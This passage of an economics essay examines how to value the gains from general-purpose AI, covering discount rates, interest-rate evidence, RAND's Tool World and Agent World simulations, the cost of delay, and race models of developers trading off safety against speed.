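In software, marketing and other office work, where mistakes do little harm and the product is digital, AI will therefore probably spread much faster than electricity did. We have less reason to expect unusual speed in hospitals, on building sites or in homes. Since Russell's scenario is mainly about houses, food, transport and medical care, a 20-year delay is a more reasonable assumption for his calculation than no delay.

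### Which data would settle it?

By the end of 2028, national productivity figures alone are unlikely to show how fast the gains are arriving. Korinek and colleagues' modest, substantial and extreme scenarios imply TFP gains of about 0.2, 1 and 4 percent over two years, and only the extreme gain would be unmistakable. Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argues in *The AI Moment?* that policymakers should therefore look for early indicators in the data and in businesses.

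Soto and colleagues suggest comparing productivity growth across industries. It is already faster in industries more exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but the gap has been fairly steady for years, so it would have to widen to be evidence of an AI effect. The table lists this test and three others that would help distinguish fast from slow diffusion.

| Indicator | If AI spreads fast | If AI spreads slowly |
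|---|---|---|
| Productivity gap between more and less exposed industries | Widens, even after adjusting for hours and utilisation | Stays about the same |
| Share of working hours in which people use AI | Rises several-fold | Stays low while more firms report some use |
| Time between a successful trial and use across a whole firm | Falls from years to months as agents do the installing | Barely changes, although models improve |
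| Use in medicine, law and construction | Starts to catch up with software and marketing | Falls further behind |

The installation time would be the most informative of these, because it measures the reorganisation delay directly. No official survey tracks it yet.

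## What is future output worth today?

Future output is worth less than the same output now, but economists disagree about how much less. The present value of Russell's estimated gain of $674 trillion a year depends greatly on the discount rate. The table shows it at four commonly used rates, in trillions of dollars.

| Discount rate | Gain arrives immediately | Gain arrives after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
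| 2% | 33,700 | 22,700 |
| 3% | 22,500 | 12,400 |
| 5% (Russell's) | 13,500 | 5,100 |
| 7% | 9,600 | 2,500 |

Without a delay, the highest value is 3.5 times the lowest. With a delay of 20 years, it is nine times the lowest.

### Where discount rates come from

Discount rates usually come from what money can earn elsewhere. If a safe government bond pays 3 percent a year after inflation, a safe promise of $100 next year is worth about $97 today. Companies expect higher returns on their own investments, so economists who use those returns get a higher rate.

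In 2003, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for US federal cost-benefit analysis, adopted discount rates of 7 percent for effects on investment and 3 percent for effects on consumption. In 2023, it replaced them with a single rate of 2 percent. OMB (2023) took the average real yield on 10-year government bonds over the previous 30 years, 1.7 percent, and added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation.

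In February 2025, OMB rescinded the new guidance, which had lowered the discount rate, and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Regulators therefore went back to rates of 3 and 7 percent. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports a legal objection to the change, based on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act.

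OMB also publishes rates each year for narrower purposes, such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building. For 2026 the 30-year rate is 2.0 percent adjusted for inflation and 4.1 percent unadjusted. OMB (2026) warns that these rates do not apply to regulations or public investment. Someone looking up the official US discount rate could find 2, 3, 4.1 or 7 percent. Russell's gain is in constant dollars, so using 4.1 percent would be a mistake and would give roughly half the result that 2 percent gives.

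All of these rates suit projects that are too small to change the economy, such as a new bridge. General-purpose AI might make its users ten times richer, and that possibility affects the discount rate.

### The Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule links the discount rate to economic growth. A person who lends a dollar at a real interest rate r gets back 1 + r dollars next year. She keeps lending until spending one more dollar today is worth as much to her as spending 1 + r dollars next year.

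A dollar next year may be worth less to a person than a dollar today because she is impatient or may not live to spend it. Economists call this rate of impatience ρ (rho). She may also be richer next year, in which case an extra dollar will matter less to her. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as her income rises. Doubling her income halves that value if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

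If her income grows at a rate g, she is indifferent between the two dates when

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

For small rates, this is approximately

r = ρ + γ × g

The discount rate equals impatience plus γ times growth. With impatience of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent if γ is 1 and 5 percent if γ is 2.

Russell's 5 percent discount rate therefore looks reasonable for an ordinary growing economy, but neither of the two economies he compares is growing. Without growth, impatience is the only reason for discounting left in the rule, so a 5 percent rate would mean that people care 5 percent less about their welfare next year than about their welfare now. At that rate, welfare 50 years from now counts for less than a tenth as much as welfare today.

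### Why faster growth can lower the present value

Most headline estimates use the same discount rate no matter how fast AI makes the economy grow. Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth means people should discount the resulting output at a higher rate.

Take an economy whose output grows forever at rate g. Each year output rises by g but the discount rate marks it down by r, so its present value shrinks by about r − g. The perpetuity formula then gives

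PV = current output / (r − g)

All future output is thus worth 1/(r − g) years of current output. The table shows the result for impatience of 1 percent.

| Growth | Discount rate if γ = 1 | Years of current output | Discount rate if γ = 2 | Years of current output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 100 | 5% | 33 |
| 5% | 6% | 100 | 11% | 17 |
| 10% | 11% | 100 | 21% | 9 |
| 30% | 31% | 100 | 61% | 3 |

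When γ is 1, the discount rate rises one-for-one with the growth rate, so future output is worth 100 years of current output however fast the economy grows. Faster growth makes future output worth less when γ is 2 and more when γ is below 1. If γ is below 1 and growth is fast enough, its value today becomes infinite.

An economy growing at 10 percent a year can have a lower present value than one growing at 2 percent. After 50 years, people in the first would be about 117 times richer than they are now, and people in the second only 2.7 times richer. But a present value multiplies future output by what people today would pay for one more future dollar, and people who expect to be 117 times richer would pay very little for it. Similarly, a bumper harvest can lower the price of grain so much that the whole crop sells for less than usual, even though everyone eats better.

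Present value is a good guide to whether a small investment is worth making, but for a change as large as a tenfold rise in income, we need to estimate how much better off people would be.

### What is a tenfold income worth?

Economists often measure well-being by the logarithm of income, which corresponds to a γ of 1. A tenfold rise in income then adds ln(10), or about 2.3 units, at any starting income, so a person who goes from $2,000 to $20,000 a year gains as much as one who goes from $100,000 to $1 million. The first raise is $18,000 a year and the second is $900,000, so each extra dollar does 50 times as much good, on average, for the poorer person.

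In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) illustrates diminishing returns with the example of a fourth flat-screen television. He considers logarithmic utility and γ values of 2 and 3.

The next table applies these values to Russell's gain. It assumes everyone's income is multiplied by 9.87, and expresses each year's gain in dollars worth as much as an extra dollar today. For a γ of 1, for example, each year's gain is $76 trillion × ln(9.87) = $174 trillion.

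| γ | Worth of each year's gain | Present value at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally) | $674 trillion | $13,500 trillion |
| 1 | $174 trillion | $3,500 trillion |
| 2 | $68 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| 3 | $38 trillion | $750 trillion |

Diminishing returns reduce Russell's total by a factor of about 4 to 18. If γ is 2, no rise in income could be worth more than $76 trillion a year, which was world output in 2016.

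These reductions are probably too large for Russell's scenario, because the poorest people would gain most. Someone who goes from $2,000 to $100,000 a year gains 3.9 units, while someone already at $100,000 gains nothing. The reductions are too small if most of the gain goes to people who are already rich, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where owners of capital get nearly all of it. An extra $1,000 adds 0.41 units for a person on $2,000 a year but 0.01 for a person on $100,000.

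Estimates in terms of GDP do not reflect this difference. OMB's 2023 guidance told agencies how to analyse who gains and who loses from a regulation, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, but OMB withdrew that guidance when it rescinded the circular.

### Do interest rates show what markets expect?

If the Ramsey rule is right, investors who expected explosive growth would already demand very high interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a blog post and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They define transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.

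People who expect extinction have less reason to save, as do people who expect to be rich, so the two expectations should have the same effect. In the formula, a higher risk of death counts as more impatience. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth could raise or lower their prices.

In 2023, real interest rates were far below what they would be if investors expected transformative AI in the coming decades. The US 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, investors who recognized the error could make money by betting that rates would rise.

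*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* makes the stronger claim that a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent was "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. That doesn't follow, because a one-year rate depends on what people expect to happen over the next year.

Even a substantial chance of transformative AI can have little effect on a 30-year interest rate. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that by 2056 everyone will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing. They would then pay about 10 percent less for a bond that pays out in 2056, which raises its annual interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise the rate by 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely soon, but they are consistent with investors giving it a one-in-ten chance.

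The link between growth and interest rates is also weaker in practice than in the formula. Chow and colleagues compared real rates with professional growth forecasts in dozens of countries. When expected growth rose by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If that pattern held, growth of 30 percent would still imply rates well above 10 percent. But expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and much less in most of their tests.

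### Reasons rates might stay low

Several things could keep interest rates low even if investors expected AI to transform the economy. One is uncertainty. If AI might make people either much richer or much poorer, they may save more as a precaution. In a standard version of the rule,

r = ρ + γ × g − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

If γ is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by 2 points.

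Growth may also consist of new products, not just more of the old ones. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. For example, a person with a hundred times today's income might still badly want money for a treatment that slows ageing. Chow and colleagues also accept that rates might not rise if people cared only about their income relative to everyone else's. In both cases, fear of extinction would still raise rates.

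Inequality is probably the most serious problem for the argument. In a model by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). This can happen if AI enriches owners of risky assets while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to lose income.

Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors influence asset prices the most, and that growth of 30 percent would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. The second point is stronger for 30 percent growth than for Maresca's 11 percent.

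Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) raises a historical objection, which is that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries despite periods of high productivity. Chow and colleagues suggest that returns fell partly because lenders had less reason to fear that governments would default.

### What have rates done since?

Real interest rates have risen since 2022 but remain far below the level that explosive growth would imply. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks rates are evidence against 30 percent growth any time soon, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected 5 percent.

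AI does not seem to explain the rise in estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many of these estimates have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four of them during the three-day periods around major AI releases. The estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total over those periods.

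*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) also found that long-term rates fell around AI releases. Across 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, rates on some bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points. The declines were concentrated around the 17 dates when users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their median date for AGI.

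In a simple model with a γ of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in growth would total almost 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also consider other explanations, including Maresca's. AI might enrich shareholders who save much of their gains, or it might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against the last explanation.

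The finding may also depend on which releases researchers include. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that rates rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Officials disagree too. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower.

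Company spending suggests much greater optimism than bond prices do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025. Forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer that expectations of GDP growth are high but very uncertain.

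Rates in 2026 are therefore consistent with investors expecting fairly ordinary growth and perhaps seeing a modest chance of much faster growth. This makes them a poor choice for discounting Russell's gain. At 2.75 percent, the gain would be worth $24,500 trillion today, but that rate reflects the expectations of investors who mostly don't expect the gain to happen. If they did, the rate would probably be higher and the present value lower.

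### Should impatience count at all?

How much impatience to include in the discount rate depends partly on how much weight the welfare of future people deserves, so better forecasts can't settle it. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one life today counts as much as 2.7 lives a century from now, compared with about 130 lives at 5 percent.

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to care less about later enjoyments just because they are later. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit defended a similar view in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They accepted that there can be reason to discount a future benefit because future people may be richer or because the benefit may never arrive, but argued that time alone is not a reason.

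One argument for discounting future benefits is that humanity may not survive to enjoy them. This justifies some discounting, but only at a rate equal to the yearly chance of extinction. Another argument is that people are impatient, and governments should respect the preferences of the people whose money they spend. That may justify discounting within a person's own lifetime, but a voter's impatience is a weak reason to give less weight to people who aren't born yet.

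If impatience is zero and γ is 1, the discount rate equals the growth rate, so the whole future is worth infinitely many years of current output. This is a problem because it would justify almost any sacrifice today that made all later generations even slightly richer.

For effects that last many generations, a rate of impatience of a fraction of a percent, to allow for the risk of extinction, seems the most defensible choice. How much the choice of rate matters depends on γ. With growth of 2 percent, cutting the rate of impatience from 1 to 0.1 percent raises the value of the future from 100 to 1,000 years of current output if γ is 1, but only from 33 to 48 years if γ is 2.

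## Do large estimates justify moving faster?

A large estimate shows that general-purpose AI would be worth having, but that alone doesn't justify building it faster. The case for speed depends on how much society loses if AI arrives a year later, and on how much a developer or country gains by building it before a rival. Russell's $14 quadrillion estimate doesn't measure either of these.

Russell himself uses the figure to explain why developers are so hard to stop. In his Senate testimony, Russell called the prize "a gigantic magnet in the future", one that pulls harder the closer developers get. He drew the conclusion that governments should regulate. He asked for licences for AI providers and for rules that make developers prove a system meets safety criteria before they sell it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. (Food-safety experts had assured him that sandwiches face far more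 rules than AI does.)

This argument holds despite most of the objections to Russell's arithmetic, because developers only have to believe in a prize of roughly that kind, and a tenth of it would attract them almost as strongly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made much the same argument in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and was "such a glittering prize" that people would struggle to restrain it at all.

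### Large figures in arguments for speed

The same kind of figure can support the opposite conclusion, that AI development should move faster. If AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, each year of delay seems to cost trillions, and whoever develops it second may miss out on the gains.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that AI could raise GDP by "1 percent up to more than 45 percent". The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. The Council presents the estimates alongside the administration's plans for American "AI dominance" through faster innovation, new infrastructure and deregulation, and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race.

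The range mixes two quantities. Most estimates give a one-off rise in the level of GDP, but "more than 45 percent" comes from a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, who estimated yearly growth if machines could do all human work. Growth of 45 percent a year would make an economy about 41 times as large after ten years. The Council notes the difference under its table and says that AGI is mostly outside the scope of its analysis.

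The Council suggests that the lowest few estimates had already been ruled out by early 2025, because AI investment was then raising GDP by 1.3 percent at an annual rate. But a low estimate such as Acemoglu's is about the productivity gained from using AI, so spending on data centres can't refute it. Furman also found that imports cancel most of that spending's effect on GDP.

Estimates of GDP gains from AI measure what an economy gains by using AI, so they are weak evidence of the value of winning a race to build it. A country can use AI built abroad, just as most countries fly aircraft designed elsewhere.

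Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, told investors in a filing that it had found a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion. A total addressable market is the most that sellers could earn if every possible customer bought. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of it, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. If these are yearly amounts, the AI share equals nearly a quarter of world output, even though SpaceX left out China and Russia. The filing gives no estimate of what society would lose from a delay.

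### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, did try to put a price on delay. The study, from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers but never replaces anyone. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and can copy themselves. The production functions are

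Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ω × N))^0.65

Y is output, K is ordinary capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of ω (omega) people. Agents and people are perfect substitutes, so output is never limited by tasks that agents can't do.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys. Hardware gets 15 percent cheaper every year. After a "takeoff" year, agents can also help create more agents, so each unit of hardware supports a growing number of them. Agents also work in research, so technology improves faster.

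Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 times |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 times |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 times |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large. Much of that multiple comes from a few extreme runs, in some of which Agent World was hundreds or thousands of times larger. The median growth gap was 2.6 points, which over 20 years makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster because agents were too scarce and inefficient to help much.

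### How much of this is speculation?

Sytsma grades every parameter by the strength of the evidence for it, which few other studies do. The parameters that describe AI get the lowest grades.

| Parameter | Range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| Workers that one agent replaces (ω) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Researchers that one agent replaces | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
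| Agents per unit of computing | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Earliest takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| How strongly cheaper computing multiplies agents | 0.1 to 1.0 | Pure speculation |
| Change in the difficulty of research as agents take over | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

The number of agents per unit of computing affects the growth gap most, and its range spans a factor of 1,000. One unit is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sytsma assumes the human brain is about that fast and works 5.7 hours a day, averaged over the year, so one unit would support about four agents. That is over 400 times the highest value in the range. Agents may well need far more computing than a brain does, but Sytsma doesn't explain the difference. If the brain is the better guide, Agent World would grow much faster than it does in the study.

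The model also assumes that research gets harder more slowly than most evidence suggests. Its equations appear to imply returns to research of around 2, compared with about one-third for the US economy. Returns above one are enough for automated research to cause explosive growth, which helps explain the extreme runs.

Tool World, on the other hand, looks too poor. In that scenario, AI tools speed up research but don't directly help clerks, programmers or doctors get more work done. The total gain is 3 percent of GDP after 20 years, less than half of what Goldman Sachs expected from ten years of generative AI. Part of the gap between the two worlds is therefore the ordinary productivity gain that most other estimates are meant to measure, and a country that limited AI to tools could still get that gain.

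Sytsma also finds a threshold. In runs where agents made up at least 90 percent of researchers, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045, while a small share of agents added little. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefit. But the runs don't show how much a given economy would gain by choosing to use more agents, because they differ in their assumptions as well as in their number of agents. The runs with the most agents are largely those in which the random draw made agents cheap and productive.

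### What would safety have to be worth?

Sytsma next calculated how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to offset its lower output. The calculation compares the present value of output in the two worlds across all 1,000 runs, using an 8 percent discount rate.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Benefit needed, in years of 2025 GDP | The same benefit as extra Tool World output |
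|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 years | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 years | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2 years | 10% |

The required benefit falls as risk aversion rises, because a cautious planner gives more weight to the runs in which agents add little. The only risk in Agent World is that the parameters turn out badly. Sytsma rules out catastrophe by assuming that developers have solved safety and alignment.

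The study describes these percentages in two incompatible ways. The printed equation is

1 + b = value of Tool World / value of Agent World

where each value is the guaranteed output that the planner would accept in place of the uncertain one. Agent World is worth more, so b comes out negative. It is the cut that would bring Agent World down to Tool World's level, and the text accordingly describes b as a percentage of Agent World's output. The note under the results table instead describes b as an increase in Tool World's output.

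The amounts in years of GDP show that the note is right. At a discount rate of 8 percent, 20 years of output in an economy growing by 2 percent a year are worth about 12 years of its initial GDP. An increase of 23 percent is then worth 2.8 years and one of 10 percent is worth 1.2 years, as in the table. The equation is probably upside down. If the percentages were shares of Agent World's output, the required benefit would be about 1.4 to 3.7 years of GDP instead of 1.2 to 2.8.

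Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, given how much a catastrophe could cost. But the threshold covers only the years to 2045. If the difference in growth continued after that, the safety benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 years of GDP.

### What would a year's delay cost?

To estimate the value of speed within Agent World, Sytsma moved the takeoff forward by one year and summed the resulting increases in annual output from just before takeoff to 2045, discounted to 2025. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the median gain is 0.6 years of GDP, or about 5 percent of annual GDP (roughly $1.4 trillion for the United States) for each month of acceleration. The middle 90 percent of runs range from 0.2 to 3.8 years of GDP. The median is 0.7 at a discount rate of 5 percent and 0.4 at 12 percent.

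This method overstates the value of an earlier takeoff because it moves the whole economy forward by a year, not just the AI. For an economy with no AI that grows by 2 percent a year, the method would still give about 0.2 years of GDP. The lowest estimates in the range are also about 0.2, so in those runs an earlier takeoff is worth almost nothing. Subtracting ordinary growth from the median leaves about 0.4 years of GDP, or a little over $0.9 trillion a month.

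Sytsma then divides the safety benefit of 1.2 years of GDP by the cost of delay, 0.05 years of GDP per month, to get 24 months. Sytsma infers that safety measures which delay AI by roughly two years or more would cost more than the threshold that justifies Tool World.

The division doesn't show how long a delay is worth accepting, because both numbers measure losses. Society loses the 1.2 years of GDP if it builds no agents before 2045, and the 5 percent for each month it builds them late. Dividing one by the other gives the delay at which society would lose as much as it would by doing without agents altogether. To judge whether a delay is too long, we need to compare the loss it causes with the harm it prevents. Even a three-year delay would be worthwhile if it prevented a large enough disaster. But in this model a delay can't prevent any harm, because alignment is already solved.

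The 24-month figure also depends on which results go into it. The 1.2 is for an extremely risk-averse planner, while the 0.05 is a median that does not account for risk aversion. With the figure for γ = 0.5, the result is 56 months. Keeping the 1.2 but using the top and bottom of the range for a year's delay gives a range of four months to six years.

The estimates are more useful for working out how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose hasty development leads to an accident, after which governments ban AI agents until 2045. The loss is about 2.8 years of GDP for a planner who is not very risk-averse. A year's delay costs 0.6 years of GDP, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than about 21 percentage points. If the accident cost ten years of GDP, a reduction of 6 points would be enough.

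Sytsma doesn't recommend acceleration, and warns that the study's estimate of the value of speed, $1.4 trillion a month, ignores how rushing might compromise the safety work that Agent World depends on. The estimate is easy to quote without that warning.

### How much would the winner keep?

All of these estimates measure gains to society, but a developer deciding how fast to move cares mostly about its own share. That share has usually been small. In a 2004 paper, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured around 7 percent at first, but imitation then reduced their profits by roughly 20 percent a year. Customers got nearly all of the rest through lower prices and better products.

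AI chatbots seem to fit this pattern so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that chatbots' value to US users is about twelve times what the main vendors earn from consumers worldwide.

Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, argues that the first company to reach AGI won't capture the windfall its investors expect. He believes many of them hope for something like the world's whole white-collar wage bill, about $30 trillion a year. But rival models are close behind, Chinese developers give away good ones that cost far less to train, and most customers don't need the best model. Graylin compares AI developers with Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the early internet. Cisco was right about the internet, but its shares fell by more than 80 percent after March 2000 and took 25 years to recover.

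Graylin's evidence on competition is better than his evidence on growth. He says Goldman Sachs estimated a productivity boost of about 1.5 percent over a decade, but the bank's estimate was about 1.5 percentage points a year. He also argues that output can't grow tenfold because competition would make prices collapse, but real GDP is adjusted for falling prices.

The main evidence against Graylin is Anthropic's revenue, which by his own account rose from a yearly rate of $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026. He attributes much of the rise to novelty and a lack of substitutes. The $44 billion is also only about 0.15 percent of the wage bill he has in mind.

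Russell's explanation of the pressure on developers holds up even if Nordhaus's percentage applies to AI, because a small share of a very large gain can still be a strong incentive. If developers kept 2.2 percent of Russell's $13,500 trillion, they would have about $300 trillion, roughly 500 times what analysts expected US companies to spend on AI in 2026. If they kept the same share of $1,100 trillion, the lowest of the corrected totals, they would have $24 trillion, still about 40 times that spending.

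However, a developer can have too much reason to hurry even if it captures very little of the value. Suppose one company would finish an AI system in January and its rival would finish an equally good one in July. If customers stay with whichever they try first, being first might be worth $100 billion a year to the company for many years. Most of that money would otherwise have gone to the rival. Society gains only six months of earlier use, because it would have had the rival's system in July anyway.

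A winner might keep far more than 2.2 percent if its lead lasted. An AI that does AI research could help build its successor, so a developer six months ahead might extend its lead before anyone could copy its AI. A government might use such a lead to gain a military advantage that no rival could match. In that case, GDP estimates would be a poor guide to the stakes, because a country could gain economically from AI and still lose its independence.

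So far the evidence points to competition. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These gaps may grow if AI takes over most AI research.

### When do high stakes make developers careless?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop powerful AI in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first.

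A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team is just as happy for a rival to win safely when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it stays behind. Overtaking is worthwhile when s is greater than Δ/e, so the safest level the leader can choose without losing the race is

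s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

With a lead of 0.1, the winner's AI is completely safe if e is 0.1. The chance that it is safe drops to 20 percent if e is 0.5 and to 10 percent if e is 1.

In the formula, a team's caution depends on how much it would still gain if the other team won, not on the size of the prize. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, both teams would make the same choices, because they would also have a thousand times more to lose from a disaster.

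An estimate like Russell's is therefore a reason for caution if people believe it. In his scenario everyone on Earth reaches a respectable standard of living, so a team that shares in that prosperity has little to fear from coming second, and e is low. Estimates of what the winner alone will collect, such as SpaceX's $26.5 trillion, have the opposite effect. The value of e is close to 1 for a company that would go bankrupt if its rival won, since it ends up with nothing either way, and for a government that expects to be at the winner's mercy.

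Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can add to the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, or even just their own, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

The model supports Russell's case for regulation. A rule that makes both teams choose a safety level of 1 leaves their order unchanged, so the more capable team still wins, and does so safely. But the rule has to bind every team in the race, which is much harder when some are in other countries. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. In practice, customers may prefer a safe product, and a disaster may harm only the company that caused it.

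### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided an example of this trade-off on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to run a stolen copy. No incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the decision came less than two weeks after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record.

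At Sytsma's estimate of $1.4 trillion a month, postponing the takeoff by six weeks would cost the United States about $1.9 trillion. But delaying one training run postpones the takeoff by less than the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which Anthropic's decision postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. At Sytsma's rate, two to three days would cost about $90 billion to $140 billion. This comparison is rough because the two models define their milestones differently, but it shows that a pause can cost far less than its length suggests.

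Better protection against theft is useful however many days it takes to build, so the small delay doesn't mean that the decision achieved little for safety. A short delay mainly keeps the cost of that protection low.

Lifland expects larger effects from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one. A new waiting period starts with each model, so the delays add up. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. If it were kept throughout the takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, which would postpone white-collar automation by about three and a half to five months. At Sytsma's rate, that delay would cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion, before subtracting ordinary growth or counting any benefit from safer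 AI.

Six weeks is a large part of Anthropic's lead, which may be only a few months. In the race model, a leader can add some extra safety and stay ahead, but it risks being overtaken if it adds too much. Amodei seems to see it similarly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He asks for rules that would slow the whole US industry. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead.

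Amodei also disputes the assumption that safety only puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good engineers choose the more responsible employer and other companies copy its practices to compete for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens, but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up.

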